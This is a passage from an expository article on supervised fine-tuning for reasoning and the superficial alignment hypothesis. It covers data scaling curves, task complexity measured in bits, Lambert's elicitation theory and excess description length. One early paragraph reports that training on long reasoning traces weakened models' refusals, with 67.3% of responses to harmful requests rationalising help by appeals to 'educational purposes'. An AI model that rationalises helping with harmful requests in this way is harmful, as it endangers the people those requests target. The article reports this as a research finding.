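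In the study, the model's answers grew sharply longer during training, then shortened as performance recovered. The model at first wrote very long answers that kept returning to unproductive ideas, and later reached correct answers in fewer tokens. This fits the evidence from Kopiczko and colleagues that a model learns to reason at length before it learns when to stop.

More training isn't always better. Sixteen passes didn't lower scores when the learning rate declined over time, but a high, constant rate eventually did, even in mathematics. Training on long reasoning traces also weakened the models' refusals of harmful requests, much more than training on only the final worked solutions to the same problems. After training on the traces, 67.3% of responses to harmful requests contained language that rationalised helping, such as an appeal to "educational purposes", compared with 6.3% for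 the base model.

A developer who plans to continue with reinforcement learning after SFT may want fewer passes than one who plans to stop there. In their October 2026 survey, Yu and colleagues cite two studies in which models from an early stage of SFT made better starting points for reinforcement learning.

### Why some curves flatten

Unlike Li and Guha, Yu and colleagues conclude in their survey that reasoning SFT depends less on the quantity of data than on its structure and quality, and that adding data can even do harm. Their main evidence is the success of s1, LIMO and a model trained on ten examples, but none of these results shows that more data wouldn't have helped. They also warn that many findings in this field are correlations that other differences between experiments could explain.

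The choice of test accounts for part of the disagreement. When Guha and colleagues went from 100,000 examples to 1.2 million, scores rose by one point on MATH500 and 14.7 points on AIME 2024, so anyone who tested only on MATH500 would have seen almost no improvement. Li and colleagues tested models trained on the same data and found that the MMLU-Pro score fell from 62.8% to 59.1% over the same range. Extra data that is mostly mathematics and programming can therefore help in one area while hurting in another.

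The data also has to suit the test. On MATH500, training on 10,000 OpenThoughts3 examples took Qwen2.5 7B to 83.2%, about the same as training on 500,000 random examples from *NaturalThoughts* (83.1%). *NaturalThoughts* attributes its weaker mathematics results to questions that seldom resemble the test problems. LIMO's lead over a model trained on OpenThoughts-114k may also come partly from training questions that are closer to the test problems.

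A weak teacher can be enough to stop additional examples from helping. Kopiczko and colleagues repeated their mathematics experiment using solutions from a Qwen3 model with only 0.6 billion parameters. With 16 passes, the average was 20.6% with 400 examples and 20.8% with 1,600. The same increase in data from the 8-billion-parameter teacher had added more than nine points. s1's teacher was far stronger, but its student had less left to learn from it.

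How much more examples help also depends on the student model. When the number of random examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000, Llama 3.1 8B gained 9.7 points on MATH500 and 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, while Llama 3.3 70B gained 2.2 and 0.9. The larger model had less room to improve, and it may need fewer examples to learn the same habits. s1 and LIMO used 32-billion-parameter students, whereas most of the curves that keep rising with more examples come from models with 7 or 8 billion. But a student can be too weak to benefit. In the April 2026 study, training on the same 20,000 traces greatly improved the 14-billion-parameter model but helped a 1.7-billion-parameter model little or made it worse.

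Training length can distort a curve in either direction. A fixed number of passes gives small datasets few updates, which makes the curve too steep, while a fixed number of updates gives large datasets few passes, which can even make more data look harmful. OpenThoughts provides the best evidence that more examples help, because Guha and colleagues adjusted the training to dataset size, but their student had 7 billion parameters. A fair test of s1's result would use a 32-billion-parameter student and a teacher well ahead of it, choose the number of passes separately for 1,000 and 59,000 examples, and compare the two models on several hundred hard problems.

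## The superficial alignment hypothesis stated so that it can be measured

We need to know what the superficial alignment hypothesis claims to judge whether a score that is still rising at 100,000 examples counts against it. The original wording is that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely" in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which formats to use. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) replaces these terms with a length in bits.

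### Different claims under one name

LIMA doesn't define knowledge, capabilities or format, and the three are hard to separate. For example, writing out the steps of a calculation is both a format and part of getting the answer right. LIMA also leaves it unclear whether a model "knows" a fact that it states correctly in one attempt out of 50.

Supporters have therefore offered several kinds of evidence. Vergara-Browne and colleagues sort it into studies that adapt a model with little data (LIMA and LIMO), studies that change few of its parameters, and studies that change only the prompt (URIAL). It isn't obvious that all three kinds of study support the same claim.

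Critics interpreted the hypothesis differently. Raghavendra and colleagues took it to predict that a few examples would bring a model to its highest score, and found that scores kept rising with more examples. Chen and colleagues counted a change as superficial only if adjusting the output layer could reproduce it, and found that adjusting that layer was not enough for mathematics. All of these results could be right, because each side tested a different version of the hypothesis.

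### Lambert's elicitation theory

Nathan Lambert, who has worked on post-training at the Allen Institute for AI, accepts part of the hypothesis and rejects the rest. In the 2025 Interconnects blog post *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, he describes post-training (everything after the bulk of pretraining, including reinforcement learning) as extracting and amplifying valuable behaviours in the base model.

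His analogy is Formula 1, where most teams start the year with a new chassis and engine, then spend the season improving the aerodynamics and other systems. The best teams gain more during a season than from one chassis to the next. Similarly, new post-training raised the average score of a small model, OLMoE Instruct, from 35 to 48 without changing most of its pretraining.

Lambert calls the superficial alignment hypothesis another name for this theory, but says the hypothesis is wrong. He agrees that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially and raise its scores on chat tests. But the gains don't always carry over to harder tasks, which he says is why Meta wouldn't train its Llama chat models on LIMA's data alone. He adds that reinforcement learning on some math problems can get a base model to write long chains of thought and score higher on many reasoning tests, a change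 he considers "far from 'superficial'". He is similarly critical of LIMO, but less critical of s1 because it doesn't claim that a small dataset is enough by itself.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes that base models determine the vast majority of a final model's potential, which is close to Zhou and colleagues' view of where abilities come from. His main disagreement is therefore with the idea that small datasets are enough and that only style changes.

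The elicitation theory is also hard to test. Lambert accepts that post-training can teach new skills, but says it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new, and that it is often safer to assume the model saw it in pretraining. On that assumption, almost any improvement counts as elicitation. His strongest evidence is that reinforcement learning on a few thousand mathematics prompts can far outperform SFT on millions of examples. But a model makes many attempts at each prompt during reinforcement learning, so a few thousand prompts can involve a lot of training.

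### Task complexity

Vergara-Browne and colleagues avoid asking what a model knows. They ask how long a program has to be to get a certain score.

They define a task $T$ by its possible inputs and outputs, a probability distribution $p$ over the inputs, and a scoring function $S$. For school mathematics, the inputs are problems, the outputs are answers, and $S$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The score of a program $P$ is its average over inputs drawn from $p$:

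$$\text{score}_T(P) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[S(x, P(x))\right]$$

The complexity of the task at a score of $\delta$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that scores at least $\delta$:

$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}$$

The program has to be self-contained, so it can't look anything up. The conditional complexity $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ is the same minimum for programs that can also use a model's weights $\theta$ without counting them towards their length. The difference between the two is the information the model contains about the task:

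$$I(T_\delta; \theta) = C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$$

Without a language model, a program that always names a given country's capital correctly needs a table of about 200 countries and their capitals, which takes a few kilobytes. A program that only has to be right half the time needs about half the table. With a language model, a one-line prompt might be enough for a high score, which would mean that nearly all of the table's information is in the weights.

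The hypothesis is then that many complex tasks of practical interest, with a high $C(T_\delta)$, have a small $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ even when $\delta$ is fairly high. In other words, with a pretrained model, a short program is enough to do many hard tasks well. The hypothesis allows for tasks that still need a longer program, such as answering questions about events after pretraining, where the program has to contain the facts.

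Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. Task complexity extends this idea to tasks with many inputs and to scores below 100%.

### Data, adapters and prompts as programs

Nobody can compute the shortest program in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built many programs and measured their length and score. Any program that reaches $\delta$ gives an upper bound on the complexity. They wrote the programs in Python and did not count the code of existing libraries. Each method has a short script plus whatever the script needs:

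- **Fine-tuning data.** The program contains compressed training examples. It unpacks a batch, trains the model on it, moves on to the next batch, and finally uses the fine-tuned model to answer the test questions.
- **Adapters.** The program contains trained numbers that modify the model's weights, at up to 16 bits each. The usual method, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to a large one. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, the thinnest pair has 8,192 numbers, or 16 kilobytes, compared with 34 megabytes for the whole matrix.
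- **Prompts.** The program contains a compressed prompt with a few solved examples, sometimes with an explanation of the task, and puts it before each question.

The model compresses the data through arithmetic coding, in which a token that the model gives a probability of $q$ takes up about $-\log_2 q$ bits. Predictable text therefore takes up little space, and the program can unpack it because it can use the same model. The size of the compressed data is the training loss, computed with base-2 instead of natural logarithms. A three-token response with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1 has a loss of 4.60 and takes up 6.6 bits. If the model has already learned to predict such answers and gives each token a probability of 0.9, the response takes up less than half a bit.

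Later examples usually add less to the program's length than earlier ones, because the program trains the model on each batch before it decodes the next. Extra passes over the same examples add almost nothing, since the data is already in the program. Training on 400 reasoning traces 128 times each therefore takes a far shorter program than training on 51,200 different traces once each.

### How short the programs are

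Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B, three open models whose developers publish the training data. In most experiments they used each model as it was at the end of the first stage of pretraining. The tasks were GSM8K, IFEval and translation from English to French. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation.

| Pretrained model | Task | Program length | Score |
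|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | GSM8K | 545 bytes | 72.2% |
| Olmo 3 32B | GSM8K | 151 kilobytes | 78.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | GSM8K | 625 kilobytes | 67.6% (its best) |
| SmolLM3 3B | GSM8K | 6.2 gigabytes | 58.4% (its best) |
| Olmo 3 7B | IFEval | 3.1 megabytes | 68.5% (its best) |
| Olmo 3 7B | Translation | 499 bytes | 34.4 BLEU |

The GSM8K result in the first row is the most striking. Before adaptation, the three models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%, and a program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised the largest one's score to 72.2%. Most of those bits are probably not about mathematics, because the script for the prompt methods takes up 3,704 bits before any prompt is added. If the program used a prompt, as most of the shortest ones did, the prompt accounts for only 654 bits, or about 82 bytes. That is too short to explain arithmetic, so the prompt must mainly have shown the model what kind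 of answer to give.

Prompts scored best among the shortest programs, small training sets at medium lengths, and adapters among the longest. The three kinds of evidence for the hypothesis can therefore be compared on one scale, as different parts of the same curve of score against program length.

Pretraining made the high scores possible. When the researchers started from an Olmo 3 7B with random weights, they could reach at most 1.1% on GSM8K and 26.6% on IFEval.

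### LIMA in kilobytes

The same method gives a rough size for LIMA. Suppose its 750,000 training tokens take an average of 2 bits each after compression, which is what they would take at a perplexity of 4. Then the data comes to

$$750{,}000 \times 2 = 1{,}500{,}000 \text{ bits} \approx 190 \text{ kilobytes}$$

The 2 bits per token is an assumption. At 1 bit the total would be about 95 kilobytes, and at 3 bits about 280 kilobytes. LLaMA 65B, stored at 16 bits per parameter, takes up 130 gigabytes, about 700,000 times as much as the fine-tuning data at 2 bits per token. At that same 2 bits, the 4.7 million tokens in s1's examples would come to about 1.2 megabytes, so two datasets of 1,000 examples can differ sixfold in length.

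Even 190 kilobytes is probably far more than a model needs to start behaving like an assistant. URIAL got good answers from base models with a prompt of 1,011 tokens, which would take about 250 bytes, plus a few hundred for the script. Most of the bits in LIMA's data encode the subject matter of the examples, such as the details of a particular wikiHow article.

### Replies to the critics

Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer Raghavendra and colleagues and Lambert by making the target score part of the definition. A short program can reach a high score without reaching the highest one. On GSM8K, Olmo 3 32B reached 72.2% with a 545-byte program. A program about 277 times as long added only 6.2 points, and the largest programs didn't improve much on that. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest that reaching the model's limit may take considerably more information.

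This is a good answer to the charge that rising scores refute the hypothesis, because scores on such a curve do rise slowly with more data. But the critics are still right on their main practical point, that reaching the best attainable score takes a longer program and usually more data. The answer also addresses only part of Lambert's objection, which was as much about the word "superficial" as about small datasets.

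The reply to Chen and colleagues is that retraining the output layer is a poor way to find short programs. For Llama 2 7B, that layer takes up 262 megabytes at 16 bits per number. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried the method with Olmo 3 7B on GSM8K and got programs that were not very accurate and were much longer than others with the same score. They see no reason to limit "superficial" to what changing the output layer can bring out.

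They are right about length, but Chen and colleagues' result still stands because it concerns where in the network a change has to happen. An 82-byte prompt is superficial in the sense of being short, but it can affect every layer of the model and set off a long calculation.

BitDelta, a 2024 method, compresses the difference between a fine-tuned model and its pretrained version to about one bit per parameter. Its developers took this as a sign that fine-tuning adds little information. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that one bit per parameter is still far too much to support that conclusion. For SmolLM3, it comes to 3 billion bits, a hundred times the size of their largest fine-tuning dataset.

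### How loose the bounds are

The same comparison is a problem for one of their own results. SmolLM3's best score on GSM8K took a program of 50 billion bits, roughly the size of the whole model at 16 bits per parameter. That program contains a complete new set of weights and doesn't use the pretrained ones. If we took its length as the true complexity, access to the pretrained model would not shorten the program needed for that score. But a program that contained the fine-tuning data, about 30 million bits, and repeated the training exactly should produce the same weights, so the true complexity is probably at most a few megabytes.

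Every figure is also an upper bound, because a shorter program may always exist. The researchers tried to shorten theirs by combining a small training set with a few trained numbers that weighted each update. This didn't help, and they say it's unclear whether the bounds were already tight or the method was poor.

The other half of the hypothesis, that the tasks are complex without a model, is even harder to establish because it requires a lower bound on $C(T_\delta)$, which nobody has. An upper bound is easy to find. The 1.3-billion-parameter model from *TinyGSM* scored 68.2% on GSM8K, so a program that contains it, about 2.6 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, does the task without access to any other model. A 545-byte program seems very unlikely to do as well without a model, but Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure how much information the pretrained model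 supplies.

They also decline to set a threshold for "superficial", because they see no principled way to choose one. Without a threshold, no result could refute the hypothesis by itself. Two people can accept the same measurements and still disagree about whether 151 kilobytes is little enough to support the hypothesis.

The choice of programming language can also change task complexity by up to a constant, and a constant of a few thousand bits would be most of a 4,358-bit program. Small differences between the shortest programs may reflect how concisely someone wrote the script.

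### After post-training

Models that had already gone through post-training needed much shorter programs, and going beyond about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) barely raised their scores. Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best GSM8K score from 58.4% to 82.8%. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and post-training makes it accessible with a short program.

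For SmolLM3, the drop from gigabytes to about a kilobyte depends on the loose bound for the pretrained model. The drop for Olmo 3 7B, from 625 kilobytes to about 1.25 kilobytes (a factor of 500), is more reliable.

The drop also has a less interesting explanation. The researchers point out that both models' post-training data included material based on GSM8K's training problems and IFEval's rules. Post-training therefore put into the weights much of what a program would otherwise have had to contain. The researchers plotted the same curves for translation and e-SNLI, a dataset of explained inferences, to separate out this effect, but they don't say how much of the drop remained.

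Reasoning traces in the pretraining data would have the same effect, because low conditional complexity means only that an ability is easy to reach from these weights, wherever the ability came from.

### The cost of finding a short program

Task complexity is the length of the finished program, excluding the work of finding it. An adapter can be small even though the researchers trained it on 395,000 mathematics examples. For IFEval, they had the reasoning version of Olmo 3 32B write ten answers to each of about 15,000 prompts and kept the correct ones. A short program may therefore contain the best parts of a stronger model's work, as s1's 1,000 traces did.

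Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They changed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by training only 13 numbers, 26 bytes in total, and used fixed random matrices to spread the effect of those numbers across the network. Reinforcement learning on GSM8K raised the score from 76% to 91%, while SFT with the same 13 numbers reached only 83%.

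The paper's explanation is that SFT has to fit every token of a solution, including details that don't matter, whereas reinforcement learning provides at most one bit per attempt, indicating whether the answer was right. But finding the 26 bytes took 90,000 attempts in every run, from three passes over 7,500 problems with four attempts at each. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because another table in the paper lists the same model at 88.2% on GSM8K before training. The model had already learned to follow instructions, so the result isn't comparable with those for models that had only been pretrained.

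*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for models that had only been pretrained. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters.

Program length also doesn't limit running time. A program of a few kilobytes could make up arithmetic problems, train the model on them by reinforcement learning for months, and then answer the test. It would count as short, though most people would say that the model had learned something new. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* says in its plain-language summary that its result supports the intuition that post-training adds little new information. This is correct in algorithmic information theory,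 because the output of a short program contains little information however long the program runs, but it can be false in the everyday sense of learning.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, instead set a limit on effort. They define a model's accessible support as the behaviours it can practically produce within a finite budget. Training elicits a capability if it makes behaviours within this support more likely, and creates one if it expands the support. This definition fits everyday usage better, but whether a capability counts as elicited or created then depends on the budget. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) says that its own measurements of support also depend on the budget, and argues that asking whether reinforcement learning creates capabilities is "ill-posed" without first specifying what the base model can do.

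### Counting only what generalises

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, use the same compression trick to measure what a model learns from its data. They add up the cost of each training example the first time the model sees it, then subtract what the finished model would need for the same number of new examples:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

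Here $\ell$ is the loss on example $i$ just before the model trains on it, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the finished model's average loss on unseen examples. Excess description length (EDL) leaves out any information in the examples that doesn't help with new ones. If the labels are random, EDL is zero on average, however long training lasts.

Suppose LIMA's examples take 2 bits per token to encode when first used in training, and similar new examples would take 1.9 after fine-tuning. The EDL would be 75,000 bits, or about 9 of the 190 kilobytes needed to encode the training examples.

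Donoway and colleagues also explain how a single example could unlock an ability. The question "What is 2 + 2?" could reasonably get the answer "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". If a model can already produce all three, one example is enough to show which is wanted. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports that in real models, a few bits from one example were often enough to unlock much of a model's maximum performance when the ability was already there, while teaching a new ability to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information. Controlled experiments linked the difference to what the model had learned beforehand.

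EDL has its own weakness because it measures how well a model predicts text. A model learns the format of the answers early, which can hide how quickly it learns the task, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer tokens. That isn't possible for open-ended chat, where the whole response is the answer. LIMA's perplexity on held-out text rose during training while its answers got better, so its EDL could be close to zero or even negative. Donoway and colleagues would read that as a sign that the training had made the model worse.
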